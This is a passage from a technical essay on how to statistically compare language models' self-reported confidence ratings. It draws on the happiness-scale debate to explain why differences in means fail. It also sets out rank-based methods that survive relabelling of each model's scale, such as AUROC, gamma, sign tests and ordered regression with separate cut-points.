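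Weaker versions of the condition assume a linear relationship in which a rating equals α + λ × certainty, plus noise. Full invariance requires every model to have the same α, λ and noise. Metric invariance requires only the same λ, the amount by which the rating rises with each unit of certainty. Gaps would then be comparable across models but levels would not, because one model's ratings could still be two points higher than another's at the same certainty. The linear relationship fits poorly near the top of a scale, however, because a model that already writes 10 for most answers cannot give a higher rating when its certainty rises.

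Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assume invariance between language models, because developers train them to different degrees on different data. Their example is MMLU, a knowledge test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law would raise a model's average without making it more intelligent in general. The argument applies at least as well to confidence ratings, because training on target ratings can change which numbers a model writes, as the earlier experiment with Gemma 3 4B showed.

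### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists have argued about the same problem for more than a decade, because happiness surveys also use undefined levels, such as the "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy" that Americans choose between. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2014) argues that such answers almost never show which of two groups is happier on average, even if everyone uses the same cut-points between levels.

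In one of their examples, 20% of group A are very happy, 25% pretty happy and 55% not too happy, while the figures for group B are 15%, 30% and 55%. A has the higher average whatever scores are assigned to the three answers, as long as happier answers score higher. But if happiness is normally distributed in each group, with cut-points at 0 and 1, the estimated mean is −0.18 in A and −0.14 in B, so A is less happy on average despite having more very happy people. Under this assumption, A's larger share of very happy people implies that its happiness is more spread out. Because more than half of each group is below the lower cut-point, a wider spread lowers the mean.

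Their general result concerns two groups whose hidden distributions have the same shape. Unless the spreads are exactly equal, the cumulative distributions cross somewhere. Stretching the hidden scale on one side of the crossing can then reverse which group has the higher mean, without changing anyone's answer. Data cannot confirm that the spreads are equal, because failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none.

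For a three-level scale, Bond and Lang worked out when one group can be ranked happier than another without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Nobody in the happier group may choose the lowest level, nobody in the other group may choose the highest, and the happier group's share at the top must be at least as large as the other group's share in the middle. In the published version of their paper (2019), they describe such conditions as unlikely ever to hold.

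Bond and Lang's 2018 appendix to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* applies these tests to nine well-known findings. None of them met the condition for a ranking without assumptions. In Malaysia, no one among about 1,300 people surveyed chose the lowest of the four levels, but every other country had answers at all four, so even Malaysia could not be ranked.

Bond and Lang then asked how skewed happiness would have to be for each finding to reverse, and compared that skew with the skew of US incomes and wealth. They also tested whether the groups had the same cut-points when the scale had at least four levels.

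| Finding | What a skewed distribution does to it | Same cut-points? |
|---|---|---|
| US happiness did not rise with national income | Reverses with less skew than incomes | Untestable |
| Happiness is U-shaped over life | Changes shape in several countries with about the skew of wealth | Rejected |
| Unemployment hurts 1.7 times as much as inflation | Ratio falls to 1.0 with less skew than incomes | Rejected |
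| Ranking of 59 countries | Nigeria moves from first to last as the skew changes direction | Rejected |
| Vouchers to leave poor areas raised happiness | Reverses with less skew than incomes | Untestable |
| Married people are happier | Reverses with less skew than incomes for men, but only with extreme skew for women | Rejected |
| People with children are less happy | Reverses with about the skew of wealth | Rejected |
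| US women's happiness fell relative to men's | Reverses only with far more skew than incomes | Untestable |
| Disability lowers happiness | Reverses only with far more skew than wealth | Rejected |

In the middle column, some findings reverse easily, while others reverse only under distributions that few people would find believable. The last column is more worrying for anyone comparing groups, because the hypothesis of common cut-points failed all six tests.

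Those tests can also miss the most important kind of difference, a uniform shift in a group's cut-points. A three-level scale gives only two independent shares, and estimating a mean and a spread uses both, so the test needs at least four levels. Even then, Bond and Lang had to set the two lowest cut-points to 0 and 1 in every group. The test can detect that a higher cut-point is relatively further from those two in one group than in another. But if all of a group's cut-points were higher by the same amount, the group would just appear less happy. A 1–10 confidence scale has nine cut-points, so more can be tested, but the test would still miss a uniform shift.

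### Two replies

Kaiser and Vendrik replied that a reversal is worrying only if people could plausibly use the scale in the way it requires. In the US data on national income, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell as income grew, so the cumulative distributions cross. To reverse the finding, the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" has to be more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Even if the second step is zero, the apparent rise in happiness is not statistically significant. In a large German survey, Kaiser and Vendrik found reversals impossible or implausible for almost every standard demographic variable.

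In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) measure how uneven a scale's steps are by dividing the standard deviation of the steps between levels by the largest value it could have. The result is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. In April 2026 they asked 1,127 people in the US and UK to place the levels of a 0–10 life satisfaction scale along a line, at the distances they had in mind when answering. The average was 0.17 in their preferred analysis. Other methods, including one that compared people's ratings of their own height with their real height, mostly gave 0.12 to 0.17.

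They then recomputed 28,522 coefficients from 73 economics papers. Some relabelling could reverse the sign of about 60% of them, but a relabelling with a plausible value of 0.15 to 0.20 could reverse only about 25%. Almost none of the statistically significant results that the papers' conclusions relied on reversed this easily. Relative sizes, such as how much income would make up for losing a job, were much more sensitive to relabelling.

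By their measure, model A's lead over model B can disappear even when the labels are no more unevenly spaced than is typical for people. The labels 1, 3, 4, 4.5 and 5 score 0.35, about twice the human average. But the labels 1, 2.2, 3.4, 4.2 and 5 score only 0.12, which is below that average, and already produce a tie at 3.4.

In *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, the philosopher Michael Plant (2024) offers a reason why people might use the steps evenly. He assumes that people answer surveys to be understood. They can't ask one another what a 7 means, so they do best to choose the interpretation that others will expect. Plant argues that this is a scale with equal steps, running from the lowest to the highest level that realistically occurs. Nobody has to reason this out, because people learn the convention along with the language.

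Plant also reviews evidence on whether a 7 means the same for different people. In one study, people in several European countries rated the same anchoring vignettes, which are descriptions of imaginary lives. Correcting for differences in these ratings moved the countries' averages by only about 0.2 on a five-point scale. Plant concludes that deviations from equal steps and shared meaning are probably too small to change many practical conclusions, but calls this defence tentative. The tests in Bond and Lang's appendix provide evidence against common cut-points, although with a large enough sample such tests can reject common cut-points because of differences too small to matter.

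### Do the replies apply to language models?

Kaiser and Vendrik's rule is arithmetic, so it works for any ordered ratings. Anyone with ratings from two models can check whether the cumulative distributions cross. Bond and Lang's general result is somewhat weaker for confidence ratings, because it assumes that the hidden quantity has no upper or lower limit. Hidden certainty may well have limits, and Bond and Lang acknowledge that the distributions of a limited quantity need not cross.

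The evidence that people's steps between ratings are nearly equal is harder to apply to models. It comes from people rating their lives, height and weight, and models' ratings look different. On a 0–100 scale, most of them are multiples of five. If every number covered an equal range of certainty, 94 would be about as common as 95. Rounding the ratings to the nearest five would reduce this problem but would not show whether the step from 90 to 95 equals the step from 95 to 100.

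Both replies are weakest where cut-points differ between models. Kaiser and Vendrik set that problem aside by assuming that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Plant addresses it, and part of his argument could apply to language models, which learn from human text and may have absorbed the same convention. But Plant also relies on individual habits being random, so that they largely cancel in a survey of thousands of people. A comparison between two models has only one rater on each side, so asking a thousand more questions would measure each rater's habit more precisely but wouldn't cancel it.

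The available evidence suggests that these habits have a large effect. In the LifeEval test described earlier, models whose guesses were about equally good still stated very different probabilities. If a shared convention didn't make the models' stated confidence agree on a fully defined scale, it is unlikely to do so on an undefined one.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) separated habits in choosing numbers from responses to content in personality ratings. They gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 language models and compared the replies with those of 20,993 people. About half the items are worded in reverse. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", whereas a rater that favours high numbers will agree with both.

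People's average ratings on the two kinds of anxiety item were negatively correlated (−0.82), as expected if the ratings reflect anxiety, but the models' averages were positively correlated (+0.68). Number habits accounted for an estimated 81% to 90% of the variation between models on the five traits measured, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. The ten proprietary models showed the same pattern as the open ones, though their habits were weaker.

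These percentages probably overstate the problem for confidence ratings. If language models hardly differ in personality, number habits will account for most of the variation in their personality ratings. Models do differ in how often they are right, so confidence ratings have a more definite difference to reflect. The study still shows that number habits can affect a rating more than the question's content does, and that reversing the wording can reveal them. Ratings collected with only one wording of the confidence question don't allow this check.

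Bond and Lang's concern about spacing therefore looks overstated for people, at least for the direction of well-supported results. The question of spacing remains open for language models, and different cut-points are a bigger problem for them than for large groups of people.

### Which analyses fail

Different cut-points and unequal spacing don't damage every analysis in the same way.

| Analysis | Do different cut-points break it? | Does unequal spacing break it? |
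|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Yes | Yes, if the cumulative distributions cross |
| Standardised effect size | Yes | Yes |
| Pooled regression | Yes | Yes |
| Ratio | Yes, between models | Yes, even within one model |
| Z-scores within each model | Yes, unless the ratings differ only by a shift or a stretch | Yes |
| Difference in medians | Yes | No |

The example of P and Q showed how different cut-points create a difference in means, and the example of A and B showed how unequal spacing can reverse one. Comparing how far each model's mean falls on wrong answers is also difficult, because a point may cover a different amount of certainty in different parts of the scale. In the ECG study described earlier, ChatGPT 5.2's mean fell further than Gemini 3 Pro's, but in a lower part of the scale. The share of answers rated above a fixed cutoff, such as 8 out of 10, doesn't depend on spacing,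 but different cut-points still distort it.

**Standardised effect sizes.** Dividing a difference in means by the standard deviation of the ratings doesn't remove the difference in cut-points, even though it seems to remove the arbitrary units. P and Q are equally sure of every answer, but their ratings differ by about 0.6 standard deviations, which many researchers would call a medium effect. Default values make this worse by shrinking the standard deviation. If one model writes 9 for 90% of its answers and 8 for the rest, and another writes 8 for 90% and 7 for the rest, the one-point difference becomes 3.3 standard deviations, even though it could be only a difference in habit.

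A regression that pools ratings from several models can even reverse the relationship between ratings and correctness. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right, rating its correct answers 7 and its wrong ones 6. Another gets 40 right, rating its correct answers 10 and its wrong ones 9. Each model rates its correct answers one point higher than its wrong ones. In the pooled data, however, correct answers average 8.0 and wrong ones 8.25, so higher ratings seem to go with errors.

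Adding a separate constant for each model fixes this example because the models' ratings always differ by three points. It would not fix P and Q, whose ratings differ by two points at a certainty of 35 but are equal at 95. Any estimate of how strongly ratings respond to correctness or difficulty would still depend on both certainty and cut-points.

An ordered probit model does not solve the problem, even though it estimates the cut-points instead of assuming equal steps. It usually estimates one set of cut-points for all the raters, which assumes that they all use the scale in the same way. Bond and Lang point out that when a researcher fits the model to each group separately, the standard software sets each group's mean to zero, so the groups can differ only in their cut-points and never in their means.

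Ratings of 8 and 4 show that a model is twice as sure of one answer as of the other only if the scale has equal steps and a true zero. Renumbering a 1–10 scale as 0–9 turns these ratings into 7 and 3, which changes their ratio from 2 to about 2.3. Ratios of gaps need equal steps but not a true zero. Without equal steps, a two-point fall in a model's mean rating on law questions and a one-point fall on history questions don't show that its certainty fell twice as much on law.

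Kaiser and Vendrik showed how to put limits on a ratio of two effects. For each level, they compute the two effects on the share of ratings at or below it and divide one by the other. Under any relabelling, the ratio lies between the smallest and largest of these results. Kaiser and Lepinteur later added that this works only if no relabelling can reverse the sign of the effect in the denominator. Wide limits mean the original ratio depended mostly on the labels.

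A researcher can convert each model's ratings to z-scores by subtracting that model's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every model's mean then becomes zero, which removes a habit of writing numbers that are two points too high but also removes any real difference in average certainty.

Z-scores don't make single answers comparable either. At a hidden certainty of 95, P's rating has a z-score of 1.4 and Q's has a z-score of 0.8. At a hidden certainty of 55, the z-scores are 0 and 0.8. Z-scores also depend on how varied the ratings are. If a model writes 9 for 97 answers and 7 for three, those three get z-scores of −5.7, although the model may have been only slightly less certain of them. A different set of questions would change every z-score, because it would change the mean and the standard deviation.

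**Differences in medians.** The median is the middle rating when a model's ratings are in order, so relabelling can't change which of two models has the higher median. A's median is 5 and B's is 3, and A's stays higher even under the labels that reverse the order of the means. Kaiser and Lepinteur point to the same property in happiness data. Medians can still mislead when models use different cut-points. P's median is 3 and Q's is 4.5, although the two models are equally sure of every answer.

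## Analyses that need only each model's own ordering

The higher of two models' medians is sure to stay higher only if both models' scales change in the same way. If one model's ratings of 3, 4 and 5 become 80, 95 and 100 while the other's stay the same, the medians can swap places. An undefined scale gives no reason to rule out such a change, so an analysis can be tested by relabeling each model's scale separately, in any way that keeps its order, and computing the result again. If no such relabeling can change the result, it depends only on each model's own ordering of its answers and is valid for ratings without anchors. Otherwise, it depends on numbers that have no stated meaning.

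Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, judge statistical methods for questionnaires in much the same way. Each model can have its own relabelling, but the same relabelling must apply to all of that model's ratings, and it must keep different values different.

The test assumes that each model's levels are in the right order. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) builds a four-level score from the keep-or-withdraw and betting choices described earlier. Keeping an answer and betting on it scores 3, keeping without betting 2, withdrawing but betting 1, and doing neither 0. Relabelling the levels without reordering them can't affect the score's AUROC, but swapping the middle two could. DeepSeek-R1 often withdrew answers that it also bet on, so the choice of order matters a great deal for that model.

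### Which analyses pass

| Analysis | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, gamma or tau-b of one model's ratings against correctness | Pass | Depends only on which of two answers has the higher rating |
| Difference between two models' AUROCs | Pass | Neither AUROC depends on the numbers |
| AUROC of several models' ratings pooled together | Fail | Pairs one model's ratings with another's |
| Accuracy on each model's top-rated 30% of answers | Pass | The same answers stay at the top |
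| Accuracy on answers rated 8 or more by any model | Fail | One model's 8 can become a 7 while another's stays 8 |
| Rank correlation between two models on the same items | Pass | Compares positions in two separate orders |
| Pearson correlation between two models' ratings | Fail | Depends on distances between ratings |
| Differences in means, medians or z-scores between models | Fail | Depend on the numbers each model uses |
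| Calibration error | Fail | Treats each number as a probability |
| Using the answer from whichever model gives the higher rating | Fail | Relabelling one model can change the winner |
| Sign test on one model in two conditions | Pass | Uses only the direction of each change |
| Cliff's delta or rank-sum test on one model in two conditions | Pass | Both conditions share one scale |
| Rank-sum test between two models | Fail | Ranks one model's numbers against another's |
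| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Fail | Ranks the sizes of differences |
| Ordered regression with separate cut-points for each model | Pass | Uses only how often each level occurs, in order |
| Ordered regression with shared cut-points | Fail | Assumes that a 7 means the same from every model |

Anything that depends only on results that pass will pass too, so it is legitimate to average AUROCs over models.

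The same statistic can be valid for comparing ratings from one model but invalid for comparing ratings from different models. The rank-sum test ranks two sets of ratings together and checks whether one set tends to be higher. An order-preserving relabelling of the scale doesn't change these ranks if both sets come from one model, but if they come from different models, relabelling one model's scale can lift all its ratings above the other's. The Friedman test, which ranks several ratings of each item, has the same problem when those ratings come from different models.

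Non-parametric methods, which assume no particular shape for the data, don't always pass the relabelling test. Syiem and Velloso found 527 tests applied to ordinal data in 94 papers on human–computer interaction. Of these, 319 relied on distances between levels, and 154 of those 319 were non-parametric. *METASIGNAL* (Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package with four non-parametric measures of how well confidence ratings track correctness. AUROC and gamma pass the relabelling test, but phi, an ordinary correlation, and delta confidence, a difference in means, fail it. The package accepts only whole numbers from 1 upwards, so someone with ratings of 80, 95 and 100 has to recode them, perhaps as 1, 2 and 3, which changes phi and delta confidence but not AUROC or gamma.

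### Counting pairs

AUROC and gamma both come from pairing every correct answer with every wrong one. A pair is concordant if the correct answer has the higher rating, discordant if the wrong answer does, and tied if the ratings are equal. With C, D and T for the three counts:

AUROC = (C + T/2) / (C + D + T)

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

Gamma, which Goodman and Kruskal introduced, runs from −1 to 1 and leaves out the ties.

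Suppose a model gives these ratings to ten correct answers and five wrong ones.

| Rating | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

The 10 correct and 5 wrong answers form 50 pairs. The five correct answers rated 5 outrank the four wrong answers rated 4 or 3, which makes 20 concordant pairs. The three correct answers rated 4 outrank the two wrong answers rated 3, which adds 6 and brings C to 26. The wrong answer rated 5 outranks five correct ones, and the two wrong answers rated 4 each outrank the two correct ones rated 3, so D, the number of discordant pairs, is 5 + 4 = 9. The other 15 pairs tie. AUROC is therefore (26 + 7.5)/50 = 0.67, and gamma is (26 − 9)/(26 + 9) = 0.49.

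Relabeling the ratings 3, 4 and 5 as 80, 95 and 100 doesn't change their order or which answers are tied. C, D and T therefore remain 26, 9 and 15, and AUROC and gamma remain 0.67 and 0.49. But the difference between the mean ratings of correct and wrong answers grows from 0.5 to 4.5.

Kendall's tau-b also uses C − D, but it divides by a number that allows for ties in either variable:

tau-b = (C − D) / √[(N − R)(N − Y)]

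N is the number of all pairs of answers, R is the number of pairs with equal ratings, and Y is the number of pairs in which both answers are correct or both are wrong. Here N is 105, R is 31 and Y is 55, so tau-b is 17/√(74 × 50) = 0.28. Tau-b can't reach 1 here because the ratings have three levels and correctness has only two, so it is more useful for comparing two sets of ratings than for comparing ratings with correctness.

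A change of scale alone cannot change AUROC. In the experiment by Kim and Kang described earlier, a different prompt raised the average token probability of the same answers and also raised the AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. The rise in AUROC shows that the order of the answers changed, which the higher average alone would not show.

AUROC also allows some comparisons between models. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) reports AUROCs for stated confidence of 0.769 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.765 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.745 for Qwen 80B Thinking, three models that had done badly on the keep-or-withdraw choice. Gemma 3 12B had an AUROC of 0.505, so its ratings hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. These figures don't show which model was more confident. A higher AUROC doesn't prove better self-knowledge either, because AUROC also depends on how well a model does the task (Servajean and Servajean,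 2026, *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*).

Newer models' confidence can still track correctness poorly on a hard task. When Lee had six models match texts to their writers, only Claude Fable 5 had a significant positive correlation between confidence and correctness, and it was weak (0.12). The correlation was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, and indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4. Lee reports r, which normally denotes a Pearson correlation. Its sign depends on whether mean confidence is higher for correct or wrong answers, so changing the scale's numbers while keeping their order could reverse it if the two cumulative distributions cross. Gamma would avoid this problem because it uses only the order of the ratings.

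### Answering only the top-ranked questions

A common use of ratings is to accept a model's most confident answers and send the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and selective risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the cutoff moves down the ratings. The curve for the 15 answers above has three points.

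| Accepted ratings | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% (6 of 15) | 1 | 17% |
| 4 and 5 | 73% (11 of 15) | 3 | 27% |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 100% (15 of 15) | 5 | 33% |

Replacing the ratings with 80, 95 and 100 would change only the first column. The curve also shows the ratings' practical value more directly than AUROC does. Accepting only the top 40% of answers halves the error rate.

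The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarises it in one number. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives a formula for the case without ties:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

Here Rᵢ is the share of wrong answers among the i answers with the highest ratings, so a lower AURC is better. The formula requires a complete ranking of the answers, but tied ratings leave part of that ranking undefined, which is a problem for models that use few distinct ratings.

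AURC passes the relabelling test, but *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) explains that it depends on a model's overall error rate as well as on how well the ratings rank the answers. A model that is right 90% of the time and rates its answers at random has an expected AURC of 0.10. A model that is right only 60% of the time but rates every correct answer above every wrong one has an AURC of about 0.09. The scores are nearly equal, although only the second model's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. To compare the ratings themselves, one can report how much accuracy improves at a fixed coverage, which *Concurrent Criterion Validation* calls the selective gain. For the 15 answers, accuracy rises from 67% to 83% at 40% coverage, a gain of 17 percentage points. The gain still depends partly on overall accuracy, because a model that is already right 95% of the time can gain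 at most five points.

Each model needs its own curve. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns of a similar problem with an image classifier trained on five different splits of the data. Each version adjusts its confidence scores differently, so a curve for the pooled predictions can give an AURC far from the average of the five separate AURCs. Pooling can distort the result even more when the scales are undefined. In the earlier example of two models, one rated its correct answers 7 and its wrong ones 6, while the other used 10 and 9. Each has an AUROC of 1, but pooling their answers gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, the value expected from ratings that carry no information.

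### Cutoffs at each model's own percentiles

A cutoff that accepts each model's top 40% of answers needs only the model's own ordering, whereas one that accepts every rating of 90 or more does not. The choice of a fixed cutoff can greatly change the result. *Screen Before You Interpret* splits stated confidence into high and low at a chosen value, then checks whether the split separates correct answers from wrong ones better than chance. Of 33 models, 24 failed this check with the cutoff at 50, because they rated almost nothing that low. With the cutoff between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 passed. At 100 most failed again, because most of their correct answers fell below the cutoff. The median model gave 90 or more to 91% of the questions, so the results at 50 mainly reflect how high the models' ratings usually are.

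Percentile cutoffs can't separate answers with the same rating. The 15 answers above allow cutoffs at 40% and 73%, but accepting exactly half would mean choosing among tied answers. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) counted the distinct levels at which a user could accept answers from five models on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and found between one (GPT-5-nano) and eight (Claude Haiku). Accepting the same share of answers from every model also doesn't make the models equally reliable. Setting cutoffs at equal error rates would, but that requires a record of correct answers.

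Percentile ranks extend the same idea to every rating. A rating's percentile rank is the share of the model's ratings below it plus half the share equal to it. In the worked case, the rank is 80% for a 5, 43% for a 4 and 13% for a 3.

The ranks discard a model's overall level of certainty, because their average is always 50% however sure the model is. They also discard how far apart two answers' ratings are, and they depend on which other questions the model answered. Adding fifty easy questions can lower an answer's rank even though its rating stays the same.

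Percentile ranks pass the test, but they don't make single answers comparable between models. Models P and Q in the previous section were equally sure of every answer. At a hidden certainty of 95, P's rating has a percentile rank of 90% and Q's has 75%, because Q gave its top rating to half the questions. At a hidden certainty of 55, the ranks are 50% for P and 75% for Q. The ranks describe where a rating stands among the model's other ratings, but they don't measure certainty.

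### Comparing two models' orderings

If two models rate their answers to the same questions, a rank correlation measures how closely they agree about which answers are more likely to be correct. Spearman's correlation is an ordinary correlation computed on the ranks of each model's ratings. Tau-b compares the number of question pairs that the models put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders, and adjusts for ties. Gamma uses the same counts but ignores ties. P and Q never put two questions in opposite orders, so their gamma is 1. Their tau-b is only 0.84, because each model gives equal ratings to some questions that the other rates differently. Reporting both gamma and tau-b makes it clear whether two models disagree about the order or one of them uses fewer values.

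Two models' confidence ratings can correlate because both give lower ratings to hard questions, even if neither has any special knowledge of its own abilities. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge, yes or no, whether they could solve problems from six test sets. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which items were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

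Moran and Whiting tested whether models have special knowledge of their own abilities by looking at items where one model answered yes and another answered no. If the models had this knowledge, the one that answered yes should have done better. The relationship between answering yes and doing better was weak, and it disappeared after they controlled for differences in the models' overall accuracy. The study used yes-or-no judgements partly because models from different developers use graded scales differently, so it doesn't show whether a finer scale would have revealed more.

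Moran and Whiting needed to separate agreement about difficulty from willingness to say yes. An ordinary correlation can be low when one model says yes much more often than another, even if they agree completely about which items are harder. They used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each model says yes when a hidden, normally distributed signal exceeds that model's own threshold. It estimates the correlation between the two models' hidden signals from how often each of the four combinations of yes and no occurs. The normality assumption looked doubtful for mathematics and coding problems, and they treated those results as exploratory.

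A rank correlation can also show whether one model's ratings track difficulty for models in general. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) measures difficulty with a group of eight models and uses Spearman's correlation to compare it with another model's confidence. The difficulty measure excludes the model under study, whose own mistakes would otherwise affect both sides of the comparison and could create a correlation by themselves.

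### Contrasts within one model

Many questions about confidence concern how it changes with conditions, such as whether a model becomes more confident in its answers when it has a source document. The same model can answer the same questions with and without the document, so both ratings in each pair use the same scale.

The sign test uses only the direction of each change. It counts how many ratings rose and how many fell, and leaves out those that stayed the same. If the document made no difference, rises and falls would be equally likely, so the binomial distribution gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. A model with a strong default value may give the same rating on most questions, so the results should include the number of unchanged ratings.

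Cliff's delta compares every rating from one condition with every rating from the other, ignoring which ratings belong to the same question. It is the share of comparisons in which the first condition's rating is higher minus the share in which the second's is higher, so it runs from −1 to 1. For two groups of answers, it equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so comparing the correct answers with the wrong ones in the worked case gives 0.34.

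The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is the usual choice for paired ratings, but it fails the relabelling test. It subtracts one rating from the other, ranks the differences by size, and compares the sum of the ranks for rises with the sum for falls. Suppose that giving a model a document raises its rating from 9 to 10 on six questions and lowers it from 7 to 5 on four. The falls are larger, so they get the higher ranks, and the sums are 21 for rises and 34 for falls. Relabelling 10 as 13 makes the rises larger than the falls, and the sums become 45 for rises and 10 for falls. The sign test uses only the direction of each change, so it counts six rises and four falls under either labelling.

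Some statisticians consider the signed-rank test suitable for ordinal data. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026), which criticises the test on other grounds, cites W. J. Conover's result that it doesn't require strictly continuous data. That result covers tied differences, but it doesn't make differences meaningful on a scale with unknown steps. The paper also notes that the test can react to a lopsided distribution of differences even when there is no overall shift.

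A drawback of the sign test is that it discards the size of each change. When the differences are normally distributed, the signed-rank test is about 1.5 times as efficient, so the sign test needs about 1.5 times as many pairs. *Bayesian Rank-Based Hypothesis Testing for the Rank Sum Test* (2017) incorrectly gives this figure for all distributions. The sign test can be more efficient when many of the differences are extreme.

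*The rank difference test* (Kornbrot, 1990) proposes an alternative that recovers some of this information. The test ranks all the ratings from both conditions together, then applies the signed-rank procedure to the differences between ranks. Relabelling can't change those ranks, so the test passes. In the example, it gives 45 for rises and 10 for falls under any labels. However, it counts the step from 9 to 10 as larger than the step from 5 to 7 only because more of the ratings are 9s and 10s, and a common rating doesn't necessarily cover a wider range of certainty.

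### What has to stay fixed

Comparing one model's ratings across two conditions assumes that the model uses the scale the same way in both. If the document lowers the model's cut-points, its ratings will rise even though it is no more confident. The relabelling test can't detect this, because it treats all of a model's ratings as being on one scale.

One partial check is to add a document that shouldn't help. *LLM Microscope* (2025) compares no context, correct context, incorrect context and irrelevant context. It predicts only order, for example that confidence should rise more with correct than with irrelevant context. If ratings rise as much with an irrelevant document as with a correct one, the presence of any document may be changing how the model rates its answers.

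The document can change a model's answer as well as its rating, so a model may rate one answer 6 without the document and a different answer 9 with it. The difference still describes the document's total effect, but it doesn't show that the model became surer of its original answer. One remedy is to supply the same answer in both conditions and have the model write only the rating. When Kim and Kang gave models back their own answers in this way, the models' confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any setting, so the method itself seems to have little effect on the ratings.

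In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) had GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer the same 783 factual questions with and without web search in August 2026, stating their confidence from 0 to 1. Kale reports that search raised confidence and left all four models overconfident. The main evidence is a rise in calibration error, but the figures are hard to reconcile. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 86.8% of the questions correctly with search, so overconfidence alone could produce a calibration error of at most 0.132, yet the reported error is 0.21. Counting how often each model's rating rose or fell with search would have directly tested whether search raised confidence, and would work on any ordered scale.

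### Combining contrasts over models

The directions of the models' contrasts can be combined even when the models use their scales differently. If a document has no effect, each model is equally likely to show a rise or a fall, so a second sign test can treat each model as one observation. If five models all change in the same direction, the two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵ = 0.063, so at least six models are needed to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

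*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, for example, examines whether stated confidence agrees better with token probabilities on easier tasks. The relationship was positive in 20 of 29 models, and the paper gives a p-value of 0.0307. That is the one-sided value, which is appropriate only if the researchers predicted the direction in advance. The two-sided value is 0.061. The average slope was also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.104 to 0.347, so the evidence for a general tendency is weak.

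Counting models also treats them as independent. A base model and its instruction-tuned version share most of their training, and models from one developer may share data and methods. Ten agreeing models from two developers therefore provide less evidence than ten from ten developers. A cautious analysis would also report one direction per model family.

The sign test gives a tiny effect in one model the same weight as a large effect in another. Averaging Cliff's delta over models keeps more information and still passes the relabelling test. The average measures how often ratings were higher in one condition, not how much certainty changed.

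### Ordered regression with separate cut-points

Ordered regression is useful when several things vary at once, such as the document, the topic and the length of the question. It estimates how each of them shifts hidden certainty. The version that passes the relabelling test gives every model its own cut-points:

P(rating ≤ k | model m, condition x) = Φ(c(m,k) − β(m) × x)

Here x is 1 with the document and 0 without it, c(m,k) is the model's cut-point above level k, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The effect β(m) is how far the document raises the model's hidden certainty, in standard deviations.

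Suppose that without the document, 10% of a model's ratings are 7 or lower and 25% are 8 or lower. The two cut-points are then −1.28 and −0.67, the values below which 10% and 25% of a standard normal distribution lie. With the document, the shares fall to 4% and 12%, which correspond to −1.75 and −1.18. Both values are about 0.5 lower, so a rise of half a standard deviation in hidden certainty explains both changes. In practice, software estimates the cut-points and effects together. For repeated measurements, Syiem and Velloso recommend a mixed version of this regression, which can account for the same questions appearing in both conditions.

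Because each model has its own cut-points, the regression can't separate a model's average certainty from its habits in using the scale. It can estimate how a document changes each model's certainty, but not which model is more certain without a document. This analysis also has to assume that the document doesn't change the model's cut-points.

The standard version also assumes that hidden certainty has the same spread in both conditions. Suppose the document doubles the spread without changing the average. With the same cut-points, the share of ratings at 7 or lower would rise from 10% to 26%, and the share at 8 or lower from 25% to 37%. Ordered regression would then estimate that certainty fell by roughly half a standard deviation, although the average didn't change. This is a realistic danger for language models because most of their ratings are near the top of the scale, which puts the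 cut-points below the average. *Tree-Structured Scale Effects in Binary and Ordinal Regression* (2019) warns that ignoring differences in spread can make ordered regression models very misleading.

The remedy is to estimate the spread too. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) describes a regression in which both the average and the spread differ between groups. One group can serve as a reference, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This works for one model in two conditions if the model uses at least three levels. With three levels, the two conditions give four independent shares, just enough to estimate two cut-points and the other condition's average and spread.

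The units of an effect also differ between models. If β is 0.5 for one model and 1.0 for another, the document had twice the effect on the second model, relative to how much each model's certainty varies from question to question. The second model's certainty may not have risen twice as much, because it may vary less.

### What contrasts can identify when habits differ

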